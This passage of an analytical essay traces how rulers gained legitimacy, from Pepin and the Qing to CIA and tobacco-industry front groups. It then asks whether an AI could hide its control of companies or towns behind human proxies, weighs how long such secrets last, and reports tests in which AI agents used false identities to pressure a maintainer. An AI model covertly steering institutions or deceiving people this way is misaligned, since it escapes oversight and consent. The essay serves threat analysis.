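The annals date from about forty years later, when Pepin's son Charlemagne was king, so the family may have changed the story in its own favor. Pepin had wanted approval for one change of dynasty, but later popes used the story as a precedent for deposing kings. In 1081 Pope Gregory VII defended his right to depose the German king Henry IV partly by recalling that an earlier pope had removed the last Merovingian.

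William presented his conquest as an inheritance. He said that the childless King Edward had promised him the throne and that Harold, who took it when Edward died, was a usurper. His land survey, Domesday Book, recorded who had owned each estate in Edward's time and largely ignored Harold's reign. The archbishop made him swear to treat the English as well as the best of their earlier kings had. He kept this promise badly. His army devastated the north after a series of revolts, and within twenty years his followers had taken nearly all the land of the English nobility.

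William the Conqueror's sons made more concessions to win acceptance than he had. When Norman barons rebelled in 1088, William II promised the English better laws and lower taxes, and English soldiers fought for him. In 1100 Henry I took the throne while his elder brother was abroad. He issued a charter limiting what kings could demand and married a descendant of the old English royal family. The barons who forced Magna Carta on King John in 1215 used Henry's charter as a model.

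Augustus fits the bargain less well. After winning a civil war, he formally returned the state to the Senate and people in 27 BC, and the Senate gave him back the provinces that held most of the army. He governed through powers that had belonged to republican offices and refused to become dictator, the title Julius Caesar had held when senators murdered him. Senators kept their careers and their dignity, but Augustus had already removed many of them, and the rest could hardly refuse a man with so many legions. Their recognition probably helped him less than the passage of time and the peace that followed decades of civil war. The historian Tacitus remarked that few people who had seen the republic were still alive when Augustus died in AD 14. Senators discussed restoring it after the emperor Caligula was murdered in AD 41, but the palace guard chose the next emperor.

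The Qing were Manchus from the north-east. They captured Beijing in 1644, a few weeks after a Chinese rebel army had taken it and the last Ming emperor had hanged himself. So they could claim to be punishing the rebels, and they gave the dead emperor a proper burial. The Mandate of Heaven, the belief that heaven grants the right to rule, also helped them, because people could take the fall of the Ming as a sign that heaven had withdrawn that right from the dynasty.

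The new Qing dynasty performed the traditional imperial sacrifices, and in 1646 it resumed the examinations through which Chinese scholars became officials. A candidate who sat them only to get a job still publicly accepted the emperor's right to give him one. Beetham counts such acts as consent even when the motive is self-interest.

The Qing also made a serious mistake in 1645, when they ordered Chinese men to shave the front of the head and wear a pigtail in the Manchu style. Cities that had surrendered peacefully revolted, and Qing armies massacred their inhabitants. In 1679 the Kangxi emperor held a special examination for distinguished scholars, some of them still loyal to the Ming, and had those who passed work on the Ming dynasty's official history. Several of those invited refused to take part. The last Ming loyalists surrendered on Taiwan in 1683, but revolutionaries were still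 denouncing the Manchus as foreigners when they overthrew the Qing in 1911.

### Governing well enough

A conqueror can also try to win people over by governing well. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1993 why even a bandit might do this. A *roving bandit* robs a village and moves on, so he takes everything he can carry, and the villagers soon stop growing more than they can eat or hide. A *stationary bandit* settles down, drives away other robbers and takes a regular share of the harvest as a tax, so he gains when the villagers grow more. One of Olson's examples was the Chinese warlord Feng Yuxiang, who suppressed thieves and helped defeat a large band of roving robbers. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the robbers.

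Suppose the villagers would grow 100 sacks of grain if the bandit took nothing, and one fewer for every percentage point he takes. If he takes 90 per cent, they grow 10 sacks and he gets 9. He does best by taking 50 per cent, because they then grow 50 sacks and he gets 25.

The ruler will also pay for improvements if his half of the extra harvest covers the cost. If a dyke costs 4 sacks a year and adds 10, he would get 5, so he builds it. If it adds only 6, he would get 3, so he doesn't build it, although the village as a whole would be better off. A selfish ruler therefore provides some of the protection and public works that his subjects need, but not all.

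The villagers may be grateful to the bandit without thinking he has a right to the grain. If another bandit offered to take only 40 per cent, they would probably welcome him. Hume would have called their attitude an opinion of interest. Greif and Rubin use two American presidents to make the same distinction between effectiveness and legitimacy. Most of the population accepted that James Buchanan was president, though he was one of the least effective. His successor, Abraham Lincoln, was one of the most effective, but many Southern Democrats considered him illegitimate.

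The sociologist Michael Hechter (2015) goes further than Olson, arguing in *Legitimating Alien Rule* that foreign rulers can become legitimate if they govern effectively and fairly. By effective government he means a growing economy and public services that suit the local culture, and by fair government he means that rulers follow fair procedures. Medieval Genoa is one of his cases. Its leading families could not trust one another, so from the 1190s the city hired outsiders to govern it, usually for a year at a time.

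The Genoese accepted foreigners as governors, but they chose these governors, who had not conquered the city and soon went home. Hechter's comparison of Taiwan and Korea under Japanese rule is more relevant. Many Taiwanese came to accept the Japanese, while most Koreans hated them. Hechter thinks this is because Japan governed Taiwan more fairly and effectively. Other differences could also explain it. Korea had been a kingdom for centuries, while Taiwan had been a remote part of the Qing empire. Some Taiwanese also thought better of the Japanese after 1945, when the Chinese government that replaced them turned out to be corrupt and violent.

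Hechter (2014), in *Conclusion*, concedes that the record of foreign rulers has often been lamentable; but it is unclear how much of their trouble comes from being foreign. Horne, Ben-Nun Bloom and colleagues (2016), in *The Legitimacy of Alien Rulers*, note that little empirical evidence supports the common view that foreign rulers lack legitimacy.

### Passing on a stolen throne

A stationary bandit has reason to govern well only while he expects to stay. If he thinks his captains will kill him before the next harvest, he should take everything now. His death also threatens his captains, because the next ruler may not reward them. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) recounts that in Europe before the French Revolution, a monarch's death often led to civil war or a foreign invasion.

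Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, describe two dangers a king faces. If he has no clear heir, his supporters may start planning for a struggle before he dies, and some may decide to strike first. But an heir has a reason to get rid of him. Primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits, reduces both dangers. Everybody knows who comes next, and the son is usually young enough to wait, while a king's brother is closer to him in age and may not live long enough to inherit.

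Kokkonen and Sundell studied 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him, forced him to abdicate or killed him in a civil war.

| | Eldest son inherits | Election | Brother inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign in years | 21.6 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
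| Average age gap to successor in years | 22.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 |

Perhaps only kings who were already secure could introduce primogeniture, so Kokkonen and Sundell also compared different periods in the same country. They found that the risk of deposition was about two-thirds lower under primogeniture than under election, but kings may still have changed the rule when their position improved. Kokkonen and Sundell also counted a new succession law only if at least one heir had taken the throne under it and survived his first year, so a law that failed at once does not count against primogeniture. But they got similar results when they counted long-standing custom as well as law.

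Kokkonen and Sundell's figures give only weak support to the idea behind the Tudor bargain, that sharing power with a parliament made a king safer. Monarchs in countries with a parliament were about half as likely to be deposed as those in countries without one, but this difference disappeared in comparisons of periods within the same country. However, they measured power-sharing crudely, recording only whether a parliament had met at least once in a century.

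A rule of inheritance helps a usurper mainly by making his son a rightful heir, which he can't be himself. Hugh Capet became king of France by election in 987, although the previous dynasty still had a claimant, and he had his own son crowned the same year. His descendants kept crowning their sons during their own reigns for nearly two centuries, then stopped, presumably because nobody still doubted that the son would inherit.

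### When foreign armies succeed

Modern armies have seldom succeeded even at the easier task of governing a foreign country for a few years. Edelstein (2004), in *Occupational Hazards*, judged 7 of the 24 military occupations he examined, all begun in 1815 or later, to be successes, 4 mixed and 13 failures. He counted an occupation as a success if it protected the occupier's interests well after the troops left and justified its cost. His results therefore measure only indirectly whether the population accepted the occupation.

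Edelstein argues that an occupier needs years to achieve anything, but people grow more hostile the longer the troops stay. He names three conditions that make the occupied population more patient: they need help rebuilding after a destructive war, they and the occupier fear the same enemy, and they have good reason to believe the occupier will leave. The common enemy seems to matter most. Of the seven occupations in which both sides feared the same outside threat, six succeeded and one had mixed results. Of the other seventeen, only one succeeded.

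These figures are less conclusive than they look, because all seven cases with a common enemy date from the end of the Second World War and the start of the Cold War, when several other things also favoured the occupiers. For example, the United States was rich, the old regimes in West Germany and Japan had been utterly defeated, and both countries already had modern economies.

In Japan the Americans also had something like a legitimating agent in the emperor, whom they kept as a symbolic leader. Edelstein thinks this reduced opposition. In Haiti, which American marines occupied from 1915 to 1934, they tried to create the appearance of consent. One of their officers described an election in which they found 400 people who would vote for their preferred candidate, gave five minutes' notice that the polls were opening, and closed them once those people had voted. Haitians who knew this had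 little reason to accept the winner.

Edelstein left out colonies and annexed territory, so his figures don't directly measure how often permanent conquest succeeds, but they do suggest that it is harder than temporary occupation. If people tolerate foreign troops partly because they expect them to leave, a conqueror who intends to stay lacks that advantage.

### Kings who did not last

Napoleon tried to turn force into legitimacy in Spain and failed. In 1808 he summoned the Spanish king and the king's son Ferdinand to Bayonne, in France, made both give up the throne, and gave it to his own brother Joseph. He then called an assembly of Spanish notables there, which approved a constitution. Joseph offered real reforms, and Napoleon abolished the Inquisition. But the notables had met in France under Napoleon's supervision and were plainly in no position to refuse him. Many priests preached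 against the French, and Spaniards set up their own governing councils and later a parliament in Ferdinand's name. Napoleon kept hundreds of thousands of soldiers in Spain, but Joseph had to leave for good in 1813.

William the Conqueror was luckier than Joseph Bonaparte because he faced weaker rivals. Harold was dead, and King Edward's nearest male relative was a boy with few supporters. Joseph's opponents could unite behind Ferdinand, who was still alive.

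Recognition by a respectable body does not always save a usurper. Richard III took the English throne in 1483, and Parliament confirmed his title the following year, but he was killed at Bosworth in August 1485. If he had won the battle, historians might now describe his use of Parliament as shrewd.

Lists of successful founders leave out most of the people who tried to turn a military victory into a right to rule. One of them was Li Zicheng, the rebel who captured Beijing before the Manchus did. He held his enthronement there the day before he fled the city, and his dynasty gets far less attention than the Qing. Nobody has a complete list of such attempts, so the success rate is unknown.

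In the known successes, winning acceptance usually took decades of rule. Pepin needed only a few years, but his family had already governed for decades. William, Augustus and the Qing needed about twenty to forty years, and by then many people who remembered the old order had died. Where an independent body supplied the recognition, the conquerors or their heirs usually had to accept limits on their power. Augustus accepted the fewest limits, but the Senate's recognition gave later emperors little protection against their own guards.

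## Can trust be gained by hiding who is in control?

Someone with power but little legitimacy can leave the title with a person whom people already accept and govern in that person's name, as Pepin's family did under the Merovingian kings. This doesn't require deception, and the Franks knew who gave the orders. By contrast, a *concealed principal*, who secretly directs a person or organisation, depends on people believing that the person or organisation acts independently.

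### Ruling openly in someone else's name

Japan's shoguns were military rulers who governed in the emperor's name for most of the time between 1192 and 1867. Tokugawa Ieyasu defeated his main rivals in battle in 1600, but he had the emperor appoint him shogun in 1603. In 1615 his government issued rules for the imperial court, including one that the emperor should devote himself mainly to scholarship.

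Nobody could have thought the emperor was in charge. The appointment as shogun still helped Ieyasu because it gave him a recognised rank above lords who had recently been his equals. A proud lord could obey the emperor's deputy with less shame than obeying a rival family. Ieyasu could also pass the title on, and he handed it to his son after only two years.

In 1764 the troops of the East India Company, a firm of London merchants, beat an alliance that included the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II. In August 1765 the emperor granted the Company the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Robert Clive, who governed Bengal for the Company, told its directors to expect about 25 million rupees a year, of which 2.6 million would go to the emperor and 4.2 million to the nawab, the emperor's nominal governor in Bengal.

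More than a quarter of the revenue would therefore go to two men whom the Company's army could have removed. Part of the nawab's share paid for administration, so not all of it was payment for the use of his name. But Clive clearly thought the name worth having. He wrote in 1767 that the nawab kept only the name and shadow of authority, but that the Company must seem to venerate the shadow. One reason he gave was that other European powers would find it harder to object to the nawab's orders than to the Company's.

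The Company's later conduct suggests that it valued the emperor's continuing consent less than his original grant. It stopped paying him in the early 1770s, after he moved to Delhi under the protection of its rivals, and went on collecting the taxes. But it kept striking coins in Mughal emperors' names, which cost it nothing, until 1835.

A figurehead can also lend his authority to someone else. In 1858 the shogun's government asked the emperor to approve a trade treaty with the United States, and he refused. Officials signed it anyway, so their opponents could accuse them of disobeying the emperor, in whose name they governed. Ten years later, rebel troops marched under the emperor's banner, and the last shogun gave up his castle within months.

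In India, soldiers who mutinied against the East India Company in 1857 went straight to Delhi and declared their allegiance to the Mughal emperor, an old man with no army of his own. The British put down the rising and exiled him. In 1858, the British government took over the Company's territories.

### The Congress for Cultural Freedom

In June 1950, writers and scholars met in West Berlin and founded the Congress for Cultural Freedom to oppose communism among intellectuals. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) paid for the meeting, which had a budget of about $50,000, and then for most of the organisation's costs until 1966. The money passed through foundations, so most members did not know where it came from. Unlike astroturfing, which imitates a crowd of supporters, the CIA's funding went to a real organisation of writers.

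*Origins of the Congress of Cultural Freedom, 1949-50*, by the CIA's own historian (Warner, 1995), reports that the Congress used the agency's money to publish journals such as *Encounter* and hold dozens of conferences with eminent thinkers, some of them anti-American in their politics. A French socialist who would have thrown away a pamphlet from the American embassy might well read an essay by another socialist.

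This worked partly because the writers were sincere. Lobster's *The Organising of Intellectual Consensus* argues that the CIA promoted opinions that already existed on the left, such as hostility to Stalin. Warner's *Hearts and Minds* (1999), a study that the agency released in 2025, adds that secret money still brings an organisation's interests closer to the sponsor's. Even if an editor prints only what he believes, the sponsor has decided that he, rather than another honest editor, can afford a magazine.

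It is harder to say how many minds the Congress changed. Its reputation as one of the CIA's more effective operations comes partly from the CIA's own historian, and readers of *Encounter* who disliked Stalin in 1960 may have already disliked him before they read the magazine.

The secret came out in stages. The New York Times reported in April 1966 that the CIA had supported the Congress, and the agency arranged to withdraw that year and leave the funding to the Ford Foundation. In early 1967 the magazine *Ramparts* exposed the CIA's funding of an American student association. That May a former CIA official, Thomas Braden, wrote that the agency had placed one agent in the Congress and that another had become an editor of *Encounter*. Two of the magazine's editors, the poet Stephen Spender and the critic Frank Kermode, resigned because they felt their colleagues had misled them. The Congress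 changed its name, and it dissolved in 1979.

Spender and Kermode had put their reputations behind the magazine, so they had more to lose than the CIA, which many of the magazine's readers already distrusted. The agency lost the use of such fronts at home in March 1967, when President Lyndon Johnson accepted a recommendation that federal agencies stop secretly funding American educational and voluntary organisations.

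Suspicion also fell on people who had taken no CIA money. A Senate inquiry later examined grants made between 1963 and 1966 by 164 foundations, not including the three largest. It found CIA money in nearly half of their grants for international activities. Scholars whose grants contained no CIA money had no easy way to prove it.

### The tobacco industry's research bodies

In January 1954, after researchers had produced tumours in mice with cigarette tar, American cigarette companies placed an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to pay for independent research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. Its first scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a well-known geneticist who had once run the country's main cancer charity.

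The companies openly paid for the research but hid how much control they had and what they wanted it for. A board of scientists awarded many of the grants, and some of the work was good, though much of it had little to do with whether smoking causes cancer. The industry's lawyers chose other projects, often with court cases in mind. The Council eventually spent well over $200 million. In 1988 three companies also founded the Center for Indoor Air Research, which paid for studies of secondhand smoke.

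The companies mostly gained time. American cigarette consumption per adult had fallen in 1953 and 1954, but it recovered and did not peak until 1963. For decades, the companies could tell juries and legislators that scientists were still investigating, and they paid no damages to individual smokers. The research bodies were not the only cause, since filter cigarettes and heavy advertising also reassured smokers, and nicotine is addictive.

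Internal documents began to reach the public in 1994. In a 1998 settlement with 46 states, the companies agreed to close the Council and the Center and to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, mainly for what smoking had cost the states. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had committed fraud together for decades and that the Council had been part of it.

The distrust lasted even when the companies tried being open. In 2017 Philip Morris International publicly promised almost $1 billion over 12 years to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, and the World Health Organization advised governments to have nothing to do with it. Since 2013 the medical journal *The BMJ* has refused to publish research funded by the tobacco industry, even if the results are sound.

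*Encounter* fared better after its exposure and lasted for more than twenty years. One likely reason is that readers can judge an essay by reading it. A smoker can't check a laboratory's measurements, so he has to trust the people who made them, and he stops trusting them when he learns that a cigarette company's lawyer chose the experiment.

### The proxy's bargaining power

The buyer of a business name owns that name, but a principal who acts through another person does not own the trust that person earns. Suppose a mine owner secretly pays a newspaper editor 50,000 crowns a year, and the paper's readers bring in only 10,000. If the owner threatens to stop paying, the editor has to take the threat seriously. Ten years later the paper is popular and readers bring in 200,000 crowns. The paper is now much more useful to the mine owner, but the editor can do without his money.

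If the editor then prints an article about deaths in the mine, the owner can't complain in public that she broke their agreement. A court case would reveal the agreement, and a judge might refuse to enforce it anyway. He could expose her, but that would destroy the paper's value to him and disgrace them both, so the threat is most credible when he has little left to lose. An open ruler can deal more easily with a disobedient deputy, because he can dismiss the man and tell everyone why.

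The CIA had trouble controlling the groups it paid, which Warner writes "had wills of their own". The agency created the American Friends of the Middle East to turn Muslims against communism, but the group's first director proved unmanageable, and a more compliant board took over. Other groups took positions on Vietnam and civil rights that were awkward for the CIA. It tolerated much of this because a group that always agreed with Washington would not have passed as independent.

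### How long can people keep a secret?

Anyone who knows about a front may reveal it. Suppose each insider has a 1 per cent chance of disclosing the secret in any year. The chance that five insiders all keep quiet for ten years is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60 per cent. For 50 insiders, it is 0.99 to the power of 500, or less than 1 per cent.

This assumes that each insider decides independently of the others. If all 50 would talk only if the sponsor were disgraced, and there is a 1 per cent chance of that each year, the secret has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten years. Most real groups are probably somewhere between these two cases.

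The 1 per cent figure is also invented. In 2016, the physicist David Grimes used three exposed scandals to estimate that a person's chance of revealing a secret in a given year was about four in a million. At that rate, 50 people would almost certainly keep a secret for ten years. But he counted everybody who might have known, including thousands of employees who probably knew nothing, so the chance for a true insider should be much higher.

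The number of insiders also tends to grow. The student association that *Ramparts* exposed elected new officers every year, and the CIA let some of them into the secret, so the number of former officers who knew kept rising. Written records can also expose a secret, even if every insider stays loyal. According to Warner, a single funding network linked all three projects he studied, and all three fell when it became public.

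### Software that hires people

An AI system without a body needs people to do physical work for it. Since February 2026, a website called RentAHuman has let software agents hire them. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* (Becher, 2026) explains that once a developer connects an agent to the site, the agent can search for people by location and hourly rate or advertise a task. The site holds the payment until the worker sends proof, such as a photograph. Semafor relays a report that an agent helping to run a convention noticed the beer was running low and paid someone to bring more.

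Far more people have signed up than there is work for. On 11 February the site claimed almost 392,000 people, but Teletica's *Nuevo sitio web permite a la IA alquilar trabajadores humanos* (2026) reports that only a fraction had connected the digital wallet they needed to be paid. By March there were more than 590,000 workers and 11,300 open tasks, according to Becher, and a co-founder put the number of completed jobs at about 5,500, fewer than one for every hundred workers. RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles and gives no total for completed jobs.

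Most of the employers seem to be human too. For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 listings on 31 May, nearly all from RentAHuman, and found that 779 asked someone to do a task.

| Label on the account that posted the task | Listings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 676 | 87% |
| Agent or bot | 72 | 9% |
| Other | 31 | 4% |

Nobody had verified these labels, and the 72 agent listings came from only 20 displayed names. Requesters had already cancelled more than half of the 981 listings. In *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), the site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, confirmed that people who run or use agents post most of the tasks. iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* recounts that four people who offer their services on the site told the same newspaper that no AI had hired them.

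In October 2026 someone earned $70 by standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". But a Hungarian artist, Peter Weiler, had posted the job to try out the site that listed it. Anyone who believed the sign would have been mistaken about who was behind the job, though in this case a human was presented as an AI.

In Porto, someone accepted €9 to walk in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and film it. The listing gave no reason. People will evidently do odd but harmless things for a stranger whose purpose they don't know. But they have to trust the stranger with little except their pay, and one worker complained that some of his tasks had earned him nothing. People who post listings often demand more openness from workers than they offer. YeckehZaare found that 31 per cent of the tasks required proof of the worker's identity.

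### Could an AI act through a company?

An AI agent is not a legal person, so it can't be a party to a contract. When a worker accepts a task from one, the contract must be with somebody else. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, suggests this could be the agent's developer, the company that owns the account, or the platform. According to Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains*, RentAHuman's terms make the client responsible for what the agent does and for paying the people it hires.

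A company is a legal person, and in 1986 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen asked whether it needs any humans. He imagined a firm that gradually replaces its workers with machines, leaves its decisions to computers and buys back all its own shares, so that nobody owns it. He thought nothing in corporate law prevented this and that outsiders would hardly notice.

The American law professor Shawn Bayern later argued that the rules for some kinds of company are flexible enough to let software control one in practice. Critics reply that legislators wrote those rules for companies with human members, and that courts would be unlikely to interpret them differently. Some laws are more explicit. The directors of a Delaware corporation must be human, and a British company needs at least one human director.

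A human director could do whatever an AI recommended. He would then be a proxy with the same bargaining power and knowledge as any other, and he would also be legally answerable for the company's conduct. JURIST borrows Dan-Cohen's principle that the law should look at who really controls an arrangement, whatever the documents say. If courts followed it, a company would shield an AI less than it seems to.

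### Would an AI find concealment easier?

The best reason to think so is that an AI would need fewer human insiders. It could do much of the work that the CIA needed officers, accountants and secretaries to do. With one insider instead of 50, and the same 1 per cent chance each year that an insider reveals the secret, the secret has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten years.

Insiders at the Congress kept the CIA's secret, but they also worked as brokers between the agency and the group. Warner thinks the CIA's projects lasted because of a few committed people in this role, such as the Congress's administrative secretary Michael Josselson, who believed in the goals both sides shared and had remarkable ability both inside the CIA and in public. Warner credits Josselson with keeping a collection of egotistical intellectuals working together for almost two decades. An AI that replaced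 such insiders with people paid $20 to hang up a poster would have fewer people who could betray it, but nobody to mediate when its front group began to act independently.

The calculation also includes only people, but an AI runs on computers, whose owners may keep records of what it does. Banks and platforms check identities and store payment details. When the Iranian lawyer signed up to RentAHuman, he learned from the site that paid tasks were not available in his country, so even a market for small errands does some screening. Records are useful only if somebody looks at them, but what they contain doesn't depend on anyone's memory or loyalty to the principal.

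People may also become more suspicious as they learn that a stranger online could be a machine. In tests that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in August 2026, AI agents used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused. A newly invented person has no past conduct to suggest good character. The tobacco companies solved that problem by hiring Little, who had a real past, and the CIA did so by having Spender's name on a magazine cover. To do the same, an AI would need people of similar standing, who would either know whom they were working for or might begin to wonder.

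An AI may therefore find it easier to hide its role in a small, brief transaction than its control of an institution that people trust for years. There is little evidence about hidden control of institutions, because AI agents that can hire people are so new.

### Whose authority is it?

Readers of *Encounter* trusted its editors, but that trust did not lead any of them to think the CIA had a right to guide their reading. The agency gained influence over what a trusted magazine printed without gaining legitimacy. Such influence can matter a great deal, and it may be all a sponsor wants.

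Someone who hides behind a public office can use its authority without gaining any of his own. If a banker secretly decides which taxes a king will demand, the king's subjects pay because they think the king has a right to the money. When the king dies, that right passes to his daughter, not to the banker. The shogun, by contrast, had authority of his own, even though the emperor had given it to him, because people knew that he ruled and accepted his appointment.

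Someone who secretly controls a front may be able to reveal this later and keep the trust the front has earned, if that trust rests on a reputation for skill. Charlotte Brontë published *Jane Eyre* in 1847 under the name Currer Bell, and readers who learned who she was had no reason to think less of the novel. This works badly when people trusted the front because they thought it was independent, since the revelation removes their reason for trusting it.

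Suppose a mayor has secretly followed an AI's instructions for ten years, and the town's roads and schools have improved. If the residents find out, they may reasonably conclude that the AI is good at managing roads and schools. They will also know that it ran their town without their agreement, and they may wonder what else they haven't been told. If the AI wants the right to govern, it will have to ask the residents, who will weigh its good record against its secrecy.

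## Do people accept AI systems as authorities today?

The residents of that town would have to decide whether an AI has a right to govern them. Pollsters more often ask people whether they "trust AI", and a yes can mean several things. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot about a pension rule and acts on the answer without checking it. She later argues with it about inheritance tax and changes her mind, and she is upset when the company withdraws the version she likes. She has relied on the chatbot, been persuaded by it and become attached to it, but she might still be outraged if her hospital let it decide who works at Christmas. Only that last reaction concerns legitimacy.

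### Relying on its answers

Many people already rely on AI. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a report published in 2025. They found that 66 per cent used AI regularly, but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it. Among employees who used it at work, 66 per cent had relied on its output without checking its accuracy.

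Some of these employees probably relied on answers from a system they would tell an interviewer they distrusted. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because someone who lets a chatbot summarise a dull report may think it makes mistakes but that a mistake in the summary would matter less than the hour she saves.

### Being persuaded by it

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The table shows how much each kind of persuader shifted people's ratings compared with the control group.

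| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| AI | About 13 |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before the second experiment, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but it still beat them.

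The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It answered almost instantly with 294 words on average, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, whether or not the claims were true, and people were very bad at noticing when a persuader's claims were false.

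In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. By September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

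Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so they can't have been deferring to AI as such. They changed their minds about a policy, which doesn't require any view about who should decide it. An AI could argue that it ought to govern, but these experiments didn't test that, and people may be warier of an argument when the speaker would gain power from it.

### Becoming attached to it

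In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model known for its warm manner, with GPT-5. So many users protested that the company restored the old model to paying customers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That was still hundreds of thousands of people.

The researcher Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the protests. Some users had built the model into their work, while others regarded it as a companion. Users were especially angry that OpenAI had given them no choice, and this helped turn private grief into a campaign about users' rights.

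Milder attachment is probably much more common. In a survey of 2,028 people that AISI reported in December 2025, a third had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year, and 4 per cent did so every day.

Attachment is closest to charisma among Weber's grounds for authority. But the protesters were asking a company to keep a product, and few seem to have thought GPT-4o had a right to give them orders. Their devotion still kept the model in use for another six months. A system trying to stay in use could benefit from such users even if nobody else accepted its authority.

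### Thinking it has a right to decide

People are much more reluctant to let AI govern than to let it help. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults about AI's role in various tasks. About 70 per cent accepted some role for it in searching for financial crimes, but about 60 per cent said it should have no role in deciding how to govern the country.

Whether people say they accept AI systems as authorities depends on what they are asked. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, IE University in Spain asked Europeans about cutting the number of members of parliament and giving the empty seats to an algorithm, and 51 per cent were in favour. Some of them may have wanted fewer members of parliament more than they wanted an algorithm in the empty seats.

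Experiments give clearer evidence because everyone judges the same decision. Min Kyung Lee found in 2018 that people thought an algorithm was as fair as a human manager when it scheduled work, but less fair when it chose whom to hire. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people in 2020 about ways of setting the European Union's budget. People considered a budget set by an algorithm alone the least legitimate. When politicians decided with an algorithm's help, people rated the procedure and the result about as highly as when politicians decided alone. They seem to have accepted the algorithm as an adviser to someone with a right to decide.

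Some philosophers make the same distinction. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy" to superintelligent AI. The fallacy is to think that whoever knows best has a right to be in charge. A passenger may know the roads far better than the driver, but that doesn't give her the right to grab the wheel. Raz's test, whether people do better by following an authority's directives, is more favourable to an expert. But Rost points out that people have to be able to judge the authority's record, which would be hard if it were far more capable than they are.

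### The penalty for admitting it

People who use AI can also lose trust by saying so. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments on this in 2025. Students trusted a professor about 16 per cent less if he disclosed that he had used AI for grading, and clients trusted a graphic designer about 20 per cent less if the designer disclosed using AI. Schilke and Reimann attribute the drop to a loss of legitimacy, by which they mean that people see the work as less proper.

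Trust fell even further when somebody else exposed the use of AI. Suppose the professor would lose 16 points of trust by admitting it and 24 if he were exposed. If he thinks the chance of exposure is below two-thirds, he expects to lose less by keeping quiet. An honest professor therefore loses trust that most dishonest ones keep, and a rule requiring disclosure would need a way to catch people who ignore it.

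The penalty doesn't seem to apply to arguments. In a 2025 study by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, 1,601 Americans read messages about public policy. Labelling a message as AI-written did not make it less persuasive, although most readers believed the label. This may be because readers can judge an argument for themselves, as they could with *Encounter*, whereas a student has to rely on the person who grades his essay.

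### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would become a minister and make public tenders "100% incorruptible". Diella had started that January as a chatbot on a government website. The minister appeared on screen as a woman in traditional dress.

Diella's title of minister came with very little power. Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*, which relays a New York Times report from January 2026, says that Diella was helping people apply for public services online and that the government still only planned to have it evaluate bids for contracts. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that by August the government had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

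Diella was not legally a minister either. CP24's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025) reports that President Bajram Begaj avoided calling the role a ministerial post when journalists asked whether the appointment broke the constitution. DW reports that Begaj's decree approving the 16-member cabinet left Diella out and made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister".

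When Rama presented Diella to parliament, opposition members shouted and banged on their desks until the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. In a video message, Diella told members that it had no personal ambitions or interests. This was meant to reassure them, but people can still use such a system to serve their own interests.

The agency that built and runs Diella is under the prime minister's authority, according to Tirana Times. Its director and deputy director were put under house arrest in December 2025. Prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking bribes, some in cash hidden in wine boxes, and authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. IntelliNews reports that Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders and that the investigation is continuing. An actor, Anila Bisha, has also sued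 the government for using her face and voice without permission. The government denies this. At the end of Diella's first year, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) noted the irony of the tender investigation.

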